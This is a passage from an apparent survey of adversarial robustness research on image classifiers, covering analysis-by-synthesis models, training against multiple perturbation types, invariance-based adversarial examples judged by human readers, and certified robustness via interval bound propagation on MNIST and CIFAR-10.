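ABS classifies by a search, which also makes it difficult to attack because the score has no simple gradient with respect to the image. Schott and colleagues admitted that this could give their model an unfair advantage. They therefore used attacks with estimated gradients, examples transferred from other networks, decision-based attacks and one attack designed for ABS.

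The custom attack, Latent Descent, uses the classifier's own generative models. It finds the wrong digit with the highest score, takes the best reconstruction x̃ from that digit's model, and moves the image 1% of the way towards x̃. It repeats this until the classifier makes an error, then makes the change as small as it can while the image is still misclassified.

The table compares both versions with the best of the four earlier classifiers at each distance.

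| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ0, 12 pixels | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 99.0% | 78% (22 pixels) | 80% (2.3) | 8% (0.23) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 82% (36 pixels) | 39% (1.3) | 77% (0.44) |
| Best of the earlier four | – | 38% (11 pixels) | 53% (1.5) | 88% (0.34) |

Schott and colleagues claim state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST against ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, but the claim depends on two models. ABS is strong against ℓ0 and ℓ2 changes but has almost no robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Binary ABS resists ℓ∞ changes but is hardly better than the Madry network against ℓ2 changes. The Madry network is still more robust than Binary ABS at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, though Binary ABS overtakes it at slightly larger budgets.

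Rounding protects a model against ℓ∞ changes but makes it more vulnerable to ℓ2 changes. If an attacker raises a blank pixel to 0.5, a binarized model rounds it up to solid ink. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the attacker can do this to nine pixels, because nine changes of 0.5 have an ℓ2 length of 1.5. Without rounding, the same budget turns only two blank pixels into solid ink. The earlier binarized network was also more vulnerable to ℓ2 changes, with 3% accuracy compared with 8% for the ordinary network.

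The ℓ2 result for ABS looks fairly solid, though not settled. Three different attacks left similar accuracy, with 85% under Latent Descent and 83% under both the Boundary Attack and the best attack with estimated gradients. Combining all attacks lowered the figure to 80%. The attacks needed a median change of 2.3 to succeed, while the average guaranteed safe distance was 0.69. One figure is a median and the other an average, but the gap still leaves room for a stronger attack. Schott and colleagues promised to release the trained model so that others could attack it.

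The adversarial examples pictured for ABS often looked like something between the original digit and the wrong one. This follows from the design, because an attacker who wants to change the label has to bring the image closer to something that a model of the wrong digit can generate.

### Analysis by synthesis on photographs

The method did not carry over to photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, one generative model per class reached only 54% accuracy on clean images, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

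Eight numbers can describe most of what varies between handwritten 4s, but photographs of trucks differ in viewpoint, lighting, colour and background. The score adds up errors over the whole image, so a model that reproduces the sky correctly can score better than one that reproduces the truck. This explanation is plausible but untested. Simpler generative classifiers, such as naive Bayes, also do poorly on natural images.

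The search also takes a lot of computation. With ten classes, it evaluates 80,000 random codes per image before any gradient steps, and this count grows in proportion to the number of classes. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that their simple version does not scale and suggested using better and faster generative models.

### Can one network resist several distances?

By 2019, separate MNIST models resisted ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes well, but no single classifier resisted all three. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* investigated whether adversarial training could produce one. The paper begins with an artificial example in which no such classifier can exist.

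Each image belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong pixel and many faint ones. The strong pixel usually equals the class label. Each faint pixel is mostly noise, but its average is slightly positive in class +1 and slightly negative in class −1. Suppose there are 10,000 faint pixels, with averages of +0.02 and −0.02 in the two classes and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 in class +1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

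A classifier can rely on either source of information:

- If it reads the strong pixel, an ℓ∞ change of 0.04 has no effect. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip that pixel from +1 to −1.
- If it adds up the faint pixels, an ℓ1 change of 2 moves the sum by only 2. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every faint pixel by 0.04, which moves the sum from 200 to −200 on average.

No classifier can resist both attacks, however it combines the strong and faint pixels. After the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong pixel in class +1 images and the ℓ∞ attacker raises all the faint pixels in class −1 images, the two groups are statistically identical. In both, the strong pixel is usually −1 and the faint pixels average +0.02. Any classifier that gets one group right therefore gets the other wrong, so its error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

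The paper proves a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. It also shows that in this kind of example, an attacker who combines ℓ∞ noise with a rotation can do more damage to a linear classifier than one limited to either alone. That fits the 65% accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues had measured on rotated digits. The paper cautions that real images may not behave like these artificial ones.

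The experiments tested two extensions of adversarial training on real networks. For each training image, an attack produced one adversarial example per distance measure. The "max" strategy trained on the example with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trained on all of them. PGD is inefficient for ℓ1 changes, so the paper introduced a new attack. At each step, it changes the pixels with the largest gradients by equal amounts, then brings the total change back within the ℓ1 budget.

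Networks trained to resist several kinds of change usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for one kind. The gap was much larger on MNIST when a network was trained for all three distances. That network appeared robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes under gradient attacks, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that did not use gradients.

The thresholds can explain how training went wrong. Once the network has learned them from the ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training no longer find the few pixels worth changing. The examples they return are almost harmless, so the training loss on them is low even though the network is still vulnerable. The one-step attack had failed in much the same way in earlier adversarial training, but here the attacks took many steps.

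*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reported the same problem with both strategies on MNIST. The networks were reasonably robust to gradient attacks, but training often produced masked gradients, and the results depended heavily on the training settings. The "avg" network was weak against strong decision-based ℓ1 attacks.

Training on attacks that do not use gradients could avoid the masking, but such attacks take a lot of computation and would have to be repeated for every training image. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* suggests either this or extending provable defenses to several distances. It also argues against abandoning MNIST as a benchmark, because failing on such a simple data set raises doubts about harder ones. The argument is reasonable, but the failure may be partly specific to MNIST. Its near-binary pixels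 make thresholds very effective against ℓ∞ changes, so a network is more likely to learn them, and they mask its gradients. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs do not allow this kind of thresholding, the paper reports some loss of robustness from training against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks together, but no comparable collapse.

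## Small changes that turn one digit into another

All the attacks described so far leave the digit readable and make the classifier get it wrong. An attacker can also change the digit into a different one while the classifier keeps its old answer. Networks that resist ordinary attacks well may be especially prone to this, because they have learned to ignore changes, including some that change which digit a person sees.

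### Invariance-based examples

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, named these images invariance-based adversarial examples. They built a network that can run in reverse, combined one image's class scores with all of a second image's other internal values, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The method worked on both MNIST and ImageNet.

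Their definition put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added one, because otherwise the attack is trivial. Given an 8, any untouched 3 that the classifier happens to read as an 8 would count. Let f(x) be the model's label for an image and O(x) the label a person would give it. Both kinds of example start from a test image x that the model gets right and change it by at most ε, which gives x′:

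- In an ordinary adversarial example, f(x′) differs from f(x). The definition takes for granted that O(x′) is the same as O(x).
- In an invariance-based example, f(x′) equals f(x), but O(x′) is a different digit. Images that people cannot read as any digit do not count.

The usual measure of robust accuracy misses cases where the digit changes but the model's answer doesn't. An evaluator compares the model's answer on the altered image x′ with the label of the original image x, without checking whether that label still fits x′. A model that still answers "8" after an 8 has been turned into a 3 is therefore counted as correct. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every image the same label, so no attack can change its answer.

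### A grey 4 that rounds to a 1

The simplest example is the toy classifier in the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues. It rounds every pixel at 0.5, so ℓ∞ changes smaller than 0.5 can affect it only at the grey edges of strokes.

Suppose the attacker wants to turn a 1 into a 4, with a budget of 0.49. The table shows five neighbouring pixels in the row where the crossbar of the 4 should go. The fourth pixel is part of the 1.

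| Image | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Altered image | 0.49, 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 |
| Either image after rounding | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |

If the attacker adds the slanted stroke in the same way and fades the rest of the 1 to 0.51, a person sees an evenly grey 4 on blank paper. The network receives the same input as before, so it answers "1" with the same confidence.

Drawing a new digit while fading the old one works less well as the perturbation budget shrinks. With a budget of 0.4, new strokes reach 0.4 and old ones fade to 0.6, so the new strokes are two thirds as dark as the old. With a budget of 0.3, the values are 0.3 and 0.7, so the new strokes are less than half as dark. A reader may still see the original digit with some smudges around it.

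The MNIST challenge network has a similar blind spot. Its lowest cut-offs are at 0.3, so a stroke that the attacker draws at 0.3 on a blank background produces no signal in the first layer.

### Forty readers

The same five researchers wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers, and they tested how often such changes work on people. Their program made the altered digits without consulting any classifier. For an ℓ∞ budget it worked in three steps:

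1. It chose a target digit that resembles the original. A 1, for example, always became a 7 or a 4.
2. It rotated, shifted, slanted and resized training images of the target digit, and picked the result closest to the original.
3. It moved every pixel of the original towards that match, by at most ε.

For the ℓ0 distance, the program found the closest match in the same way and marked the pixels that differed by more than ½. It grouped these pixels into clusters and used a generative model to judge which clusters were enough to make the new digit. For instance, removing only some of an 8's strokes turns it into a 3. The successful ℓ0 changes altered 25.9 pixels on average.

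One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that kept the changes within the budget. Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Altered digits | Share that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
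| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Two of these figures depend on the counting rule. The papers count a change as successful if at least 70% of readers agree on the same new digit. By that rule, the text of the 2019 paper reports 48 successes out of 100 for ℓ0 and 14 for ℓ∞ at 0.3, but its table reports 55 and 21. The figure of 55 cannot follow the 70% rule, because readers kept the original label on 34 images and reached no consensus on 18, which leaves only 48. The tables probably count every image whose most common answer changed. The automatic attack at 0.3 therefore changed between 14% and 21% of digits, depending on the rule.

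### Whether the models followed

The researchers next gave the successful images to several classifiers and measured how often each agreed with people about the new digit. The table lists this agreement rate alongside ordinary robust accuracy. ABS and Binary ABS are the generative classifiers of Schott and colleagues, and the last row shows a network trained with PGD at 0.3.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
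|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| PGD-trained network | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

By the usual measure, Binary ABS looks much better than the other three at 0.4, but it agrees with people least. The pattern is similar for ℓ0 changes, where the undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the successful images and the defended ones on 27% to 58%.

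The evidence at 0.3 is limited, however, because only 21 images succeeded at that budget, and the undefended network's 33% is seven of them. In the 2019 paper, a different undefended baseline agreed with people on none of the images, the same as the PGD-trained network. The comparison at 0.4 is more convincing because it uses 37 images and shows a wider gap.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Ordinary robustness ends near the training budget, but the unwanted invariance extends further. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above.

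### A proof about the old label

A proof of robustness does not protect against this failure. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a network that is guaranteed to classify at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. The guarantee counts a classification as correct if it matches the digit's original label.

On the 100 automatically altered digits at 0.4, this network gave the original label 96 times. It therefore agreed with people on at most four of the 37 images that they read as a new digit, and its overall agreement with them was 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, agreement was 12%, about the rate expected from random guessing. The proof is mathematically sound, but it guarantees that the network's label will stay the same even when the change has produced a different digit.

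### When a higher score means a worse classifier

A classifier that always answers as people do would fail, under the usual scoring, on every digit that an attacker can make people misread, because its answer would change along with theirs. At 0.4 the hand-made changes worked on 88% of digits, so this classifier's robust accuracy could be at most about 12%. A network with a proven robust accuracy of 87% is far above that limit, so at least three quarters of digits must have an allowed change that makes people see a new digit but leaves the network's answer the same.

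At 0.3 the same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 74%, while the contest network still had 88% accuracy after four years of attacks. At least 14 digits in 100 would then have a change that turns them into another digit without changing the network's answer. But the ceiling is based on 50 digits, 13 of which (26%) one person managed to turn into another digit, and a sample that small could easily be off by ten points. A more skilled editor might also change more digits.

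These estimates suggest that a budget of 0.4 is clearly too large for MNIST and that 0.3 is too large for a sizeable minority of digits. A higher score can reflect a better classifier up to the ceiling, but any gain beyond it comes from ignoring changes that turn one digit into another.

No single perturbation budget would suit every digit. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a budget that is safe for one image is too large for another. If the budget is smaller than the change a digit can tolerate, the network may still be oversensitive to harmless changes just outside it. A better distance measure would not be easy to find either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification problem. With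 such a measure, one example of each digit would be enough to classify every image by choosing the nearest example.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) argues that changes that are small in ℓ1 distance or in the number of altered pixels can change the label people give an image. A system that sees as people do should therefore not be robust to them.

### The case for the usual budget

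Researchers had reasonable grounds for the large MNIST budget. Because MNIST pixels are nearly binary, Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and they noted that people read the altered images without difficulty. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) also reported that 349 online participants could still recognize the vast majority of MNIST digits after an attack had altered up to 14.29% of the pixels, or 112 of 784.

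Those changes were designed to fool a network, though, so they would not be expected to form the strokes of another digit. The ℓ0 changes that fooled people altered a median of only 25 pixels. How readable a digit stays depends on where the changes go, so a test using noise aimed at a network is weak evidence of how much harm the worst change within the same size limit could do.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives a stronger defense of 0.3. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between every training image and the nearest one with a different label. The smallest such distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. If an attacker changes a 4 from the MNIST training set by 0.3, it is still within 0.3 of the original and at least 0.437 from every training image of a different digit. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest training image would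 therefore get it right.

Yang and colleagues proved that such a classifier exists whenever the budget is no more than half the smallest distance. For MNIST that limit is about 0.369, according to *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021), so the proof covers the usual budget of 0.3 but not 0.4. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) finds almost no unavoidable error on MNIST at budgets below 0.5.

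These results show that the labels in the data set do not conflict at 0.3. They don't settle what people see in the images between those in the data set, because the proof defines the label of every altered image as that of the original. MNIST's makers scaled and centred all the digits, so the set lacks many shifted and tilted digits that people read easily. The program that fooled the readers searched among these missing digits.

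Tramèr and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts each digit and then adds ℓ∞ noise. Robustness at large budgets became harder to achieve, as expected if some of the required answers are wrong. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but those trained with large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network.

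The researchers also use a simple model to show how a network can learn the wrong thing and still score well on new test images. Each image has two important values. The first is +½ or −½ and determines the label people give. The second is +1 or −1 and almost always matches the label in the curated data set, but it is rarely informative about images in general. A classifier that uses only the second value scores nearly 100%, even when an attacker can change each value by up to 0.99, because that can only lower the 1 to 0.01. The same change takes the first value from 0.5 to −0.49, so people now see the other class. In MNIST, the number of pixels above ½ may be a feature like the second value. It predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, although people do not recognize an 8 by how much ink it has.

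### Training on both kinds

If training rewards the wrong label, a defender could add invariance-based examples with correct labels to the training data. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, using a network with the same architecture as the contest network. They used the program to make 500 altered digits and asked ten people to label them, because the program's labels proved unreliable. Retraining an ordinary network on 500 examples with the program's labels cut its accuracy on clean digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

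| Training | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD and invariance-based examples together | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both together lowered ordinary robustness by about ten points and raised agreement by thirteen. Adding the new examples after PGD training worked less well, with 52.1% robust accuracy and 67.0% agreement. The exact trade-off is uncertain because the tests used about 100 images of each kind and the results varied considerably during training, but its direction matches the earlier study.

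### Photographs at 8/255

On CIFAR-10, the closest photographs with different labels are 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual budget of 8/255. Larger budgets clearly cause problems. Tramèr and colleagues cite two defenses that aimed for robustness to changes of 32/255, although other researchers had used changes of that size to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another, and changes of 25/255 to fool people reliably. Tramèr and colleagues did not make their own invariance-based examples for photographs.

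The best evidence at 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Their strongest network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so the attack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three team members and GPT-4 classified those altered photographs. The team called a photograph valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule 727 were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, roughly 280 photographs, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

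The budget does sometimes change what people see in photographs, but much less often than 0.4 does on MNIST. Unlike on MNIST, the effect is to make the network look worse than it is, because the benchmark counts the network's answer as an error even when it matches the new object people see. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the attacked test set, and that their network's accuracy rises to 79.49% without the invalid photographs.

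Their count probably misses some cases, because the attack searched only for changes that alter the network's answer. It could not find changes that alter people's answers but not the network's, which would be the counterpart of the MNIST failure. No study described here measured such changes at 8/255. The count could also be too high, because only three people, all from the team itself, judged the photographs, and some CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to recognize even before an attack.

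Other work suggests that robust networks are good at finding changes that affect what people see. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design ℓ2 changes to photographs and showed the results to online participants. At a budget of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer named the original category. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people detected altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255, but people can notice that an image was altered and still see the original category.

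## Proven robustness on MNIST and on CIFAR-10

Most of the robust accuracies so far came from attacks, so a better attack could still lower them. Researchers can remove that doubt by proving that no allowed change to an image alters the network's correct answer. The certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because an attempted proof can fail even when the image is safe. Masked gradients cannot inflate it. However, the proof guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, even if the change has turned the digit into another one.

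### Carrying intervals through a network

The simplest method of proof, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper value. Consider a network that reads two pixels, a and b, and has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 0.5)

The right class scores 2h₁ and the wrong class scores h₂ + 0.1. In the original image, pixel a is solid ink (1) and pixel b is blank (0). The attacker may change each pixel by up to ε but must keep its value between 0 and 1.

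| Quantity | Original image | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel a | 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Pixel b | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Right class, 2h₁ | 2 | 1.2 to 2 | 0.8 to 2 |
| Wrong class, h₂ + 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

Each lower value comes from setting every input to whichever end of its range makes the result smallest. For h₁, that means the lowest a and the highest b. At ε = 0.2 the right class scores at least 1.2 and the wrong class at most 0.8, so no allowed change can make the wrong class score higher. At ε = 0.3 the right class is guaranteed only 0.8 and the wrong class could reach 0.9, so the proof fails.

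The network is nevertheless safe at 0.3. The lowest h₁ requires a = 0.7 and the highest h₂ requires a = 1, so no single image can produce both. Both hidden units stay positive over the whole range, so the right class's lead is 2(a − b) − (a + b − 0.5) − 0.1, which simplifies to a − 3b + 0.4. Its smallest value, at a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, is 0.2. Interval propagation fails to prove this because it treats the two hidden units as if they could vary independently.

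The ranges also widen from layer to layer. At ε = 0.3, the range is 0.3 wide for pixel a, 0.6 for h₁ and 1.2 for the right class's score. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for training provably robust networks, that the error grows exponentially with the network's depth.

For a full layer with weights W and biases b, the calculation uses the centre μ and the radius r (half the width) of each range:

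μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the same table of weights with the minus signs removed. The check takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

### The first proofs, 2017 to 2019

Wong and Kolter, and soon afterwards Raghunathan and colleagues, trained MNIST networks to minimize a provable upper bound on the loss an attacker could cause. Wong and Kolter computed the bound with a linear program, and Raghunathan and colleagues used a semidefinite program. Both programs are looser versions of the exact problem and are easier to solve.

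Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the answer exactly. A ReLU unit always outputs 0 if its input range is entirely negative, and it passes its input through unchanged if the range is entirely positive. Only a unit whose input range includes both signs needs a yes-or-no variable, and the solver has to search through the combinations of these variables. Neither unit in the two-pixel example needs one, so a single line of algebra gives the exact lead. Tjeng and colleagues first found the ranges with interval arithmetic, and they used slower, tighter methods only on units whose sign was still undecided.

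For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, 4.38% of the test digits had an adversarial example, and the rest were proven to have none. In a speed test at the same ε, verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per digit and never timed out.

Most researchers then considered intervals too loose to train with. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that a network can learn to make them tight. Their training loss is

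κ · L(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores)

The worst-case scores combine the lowest value for the correct class with the highest values for all the others. In the example at ε = 0.3, these are 0.8 and 0.9. Training begins with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ and raises ε, because starting at the full budget makes training unstable.

Gowal and colleagues certified 91.79% of the MNIST test digits at ε = 0.3 for their best network, using intervals alone. A near-exact solver, with up to ten minutes per digit, raised that only to 91.95%. The best earlier result they cite was 80.68%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they certified 32.04% of the test images, up from 21.78% in earlier work. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training digits took 3.5 seconds with their method, compared with 8.5 seconds for PGD training and two minutes for Wong and Kolter's method.

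In 2019, Zhang and colleagues bounded the inner layers with intervals and the final scores with tighter linear limits, which guaranteed 87% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.4.

### The best certified accuracies

Certified accuracies have changed only a little in the eight years since the first interval-trained networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned plain interval training much more carefully than earlier researchers had. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced AD-CERT, which combines the interval loss with a loss that trains the network to give an attacked image the same probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher network gives the clean one. The interval loss overestimates the worst case and a loss from an attack underestimates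 it, so a mixture of the two tends to be closer to the true value.

| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3: clean | MNIST: certified | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: clean | CIFAR-10: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training, 2018 | 98.34% | 91.95% | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| Interval training, tuned in 2026 | 98.52% | 94.00% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 98.46% | 93.40% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

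SortNet, whose figures come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues, has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the table. Its design prevents any output from changing by more than the largest change to an input, so a prediction is provably robust if the top output leads the others by more than 2ε. SortNet is not the best at every budget, since at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 it certifies 56.94%, compared with 65.08% for AD-CERT.

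On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the contest network kept 88.00% accuracy under attack, while the tuned interval network has a guaranteed accuracy of 94.00%. Masked gradients therefore don't explain the high robustness on MNIST at this budget, at least for the labels in the data set. Most of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 is also real.

Kaulen and colleagues found that every leading method gets nearly the same result on MNIST, and suggest that the field has probably hit a "performance barrier" there. They also report that progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has stalled. They point out that researchers commonly choose training settings by looking at the test images, which weakens nearly all such figures, including their own main results. When they chose settings on held-out training photographs instead, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse. The proofs remain valid for the images they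 cover, but the percentages probably overstate how well the networks would do on new ones.

### How much of the gap comes from the data

The best certified accuracy on MNIST is almost 54 percentage points above the best on CIFAR-10. Some of that gap might arise because harder data need larger networks, whose robustness is harder to prove. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer design on both data sets, which provides a useful check. In the table, EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training, and MTL-IBP combines the interval loss with the loss from a PGD attack.

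| Training | MNIST: clean | under attack | certified | CIFAR-10: clean | under attack | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | about 0% | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| Interval | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 94.55% | 93.90% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

The certified accuracies of the MTL-IBP networks differ by about 58 points between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacked accuracies of the EDAC networks, which can be measured without a proof, differ by about 53 points. For these networks, then, roughly nine tenths of the gap comes from the images and the budgets that researchers chose for them, rather than from proofs.

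Looseness in the final check accounts for almost none of the accuracy loss. For the interval-trained networks, attacked and certified accuracy differ by half a percentage point on MNIST and a fifth of a point on CIFAR-10. The loss occurs during training, because keeping the intervals narrow requires a network to give up useful features. On CIFAR-10, this design reaches 91.27% clean accuracy with ordinary training but 54.28% with MTL-IBP. On MNIST, the same change lowers clean accuracy by less than one point.

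MNIST's blank pixels probably explain why proven robustness takes away so little accuracy there. A threshold like those in the contest network turns a blank pixel's whole range, 0 to 0.3, into exactly 0, so no uncertainty from that pixel reaches the next layer. In a photograph, a colour value of 0.5 has a range of 0.47 to 0.53, and a filter that removes that range also removes the shading.

The nine-tenths figure depends on keeping the network small, however. Bartoldson and colleagues used large-scale adversarial training to raise CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack to 73.71%, while certified accuracy is still around 40%. With their network, the gap in attacked accuracy between MNIST and CIFAR-10 shrinks to about 21 points, or two fifths of the 54-point gap in certified accuracy. The other three fifths would then exist because current proof methods don't scale to larger networks.

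Neither split is exact. The large network's true robust accuracy may be below 73.71%, in which case the data would account for more of the gap. But the comparison shows that 40% is not a good estimate of how robust a CIFAR-10 classifier can be, whereas on MNIST the certified and attacked figures are nearly equal.

### Measuring attacks against the exact answer

Those small, checkable networks are also the best reason to keep using MNIST. A researcher who knows the exact answer can measure how far an attack falls short of it. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured this gap for the attack that Carlini and Wagner had used against the detectors, adapted to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes.

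They used a solver called Reluplex. Given a digit, a wrong label and a distance δ, it either proves that no change within δ produces that label or returns one that does. They started from the change the attack had found and kept halving the remaining range until they knew, to within 0.001, the size of the smallest change that produces the wrong label.

The networks had three layers of 24 units each, and the ordinary one was 97% accurate on clean digits. The team trained a second copy with PGD. For each network and distance, they ran 90 searches, covering ten digits and nine wrong labels per digit. The table gives averages over the searches that finished. It omits the ℓ1 results for the ordinary network, where only six searches finished.

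| Network and distance | Searches finished | Change found by the attack | Smallest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| PGD-trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| PGD-trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

Under ℓ∞, the attack's adversarial changes were on average about 12% larger than the smallest possible. That gap is small, but it can inflate measured robust accuracy. If a digit's smallest adversarial change is 0.28, an attack that is 12% off finds one of about 0.31, so a test at 0.3 wrongly counts the digit as robust.

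In many cases the smallest adversarial change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. The attack had followed the gradient into a local minimum, and extra random starts did not help much. The same attack found the smallest change when the team began with a small step towards it. Gowal and colleagues show a similar failure with PGD. At ε = 0.1, 200 steps from each of ten starts failed to make the network misclassify an 8, but an exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a 2.

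Carlini and colleagues also used the exact distances to test adversarial training. On the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished for both networks, PGD training raised the average smallest change needed to fool the network from 0.039 to 0.165. Masked gradients cannot produce that increase, because Reluplex does not follow gradients. But in seven of the 35 cases, training made the network easier to fool, by 12.8% on average. The sample is small and selective, since most searches on the ordinary network never finished. Reluplex finished far more often on the PGD-trained network, and they could not explain why.

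This kind of calibration is hard to extend to the networks in the MNIST challenge, which have tens of thousands of units and which PGD training does not make easy to check. Mao and colleagues gave a solver 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test digits on their PGD-trained MNIST network, and it certified none of them. For networks trained with intervals, checking now works as well on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, leaving about 20 photographs in 10,000 undecided, compared with about 50 digits. MNIST's remaining advantage is that a network of 72 hidden units, small enough to check exactly without special training, can still classify digits well, whereas a network that small would classify photographs poorly.

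Carlini and colleagues also argued that a defense which fails on a large data set will probably fail on a small one too, so an exact check on MNIST could expose it. Pixel rounding is a counterexample, since it passed Chen and colleagues' exhaustive check on nearly all MNIST digits at ε = 0.1 but barely helped on CIFAR-10.

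## Choosing a testbed for safety research

Researchers who attack other people's defenses quickly followed Carlini and Wagner's 2017 advice to look beyond MNIST. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used MNIST only for defenses that did not claim security on a larger dataset, so they tested six of the nine defenses on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on MNIST.

Of the nine defenses, the MNIST defense kept the highest accuracy under attack, 55%, compared with 47% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues did not take this as a sign of quality, because in theory the defense has 0% accuracy against the best possible attack, which failed in practice because of imperfections. They call MNIST a much easier task than CIFAR-10 and warn that it is difficult to compare defenses across data sets.

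Skipping MNIST saves an attacker work but leaves a defense's MNIST claim untested. If the defense fails on CIFAR-10, readers can't tell whether its MNIST result was wrong or was right but didn't carry over.

### Advice about attacks

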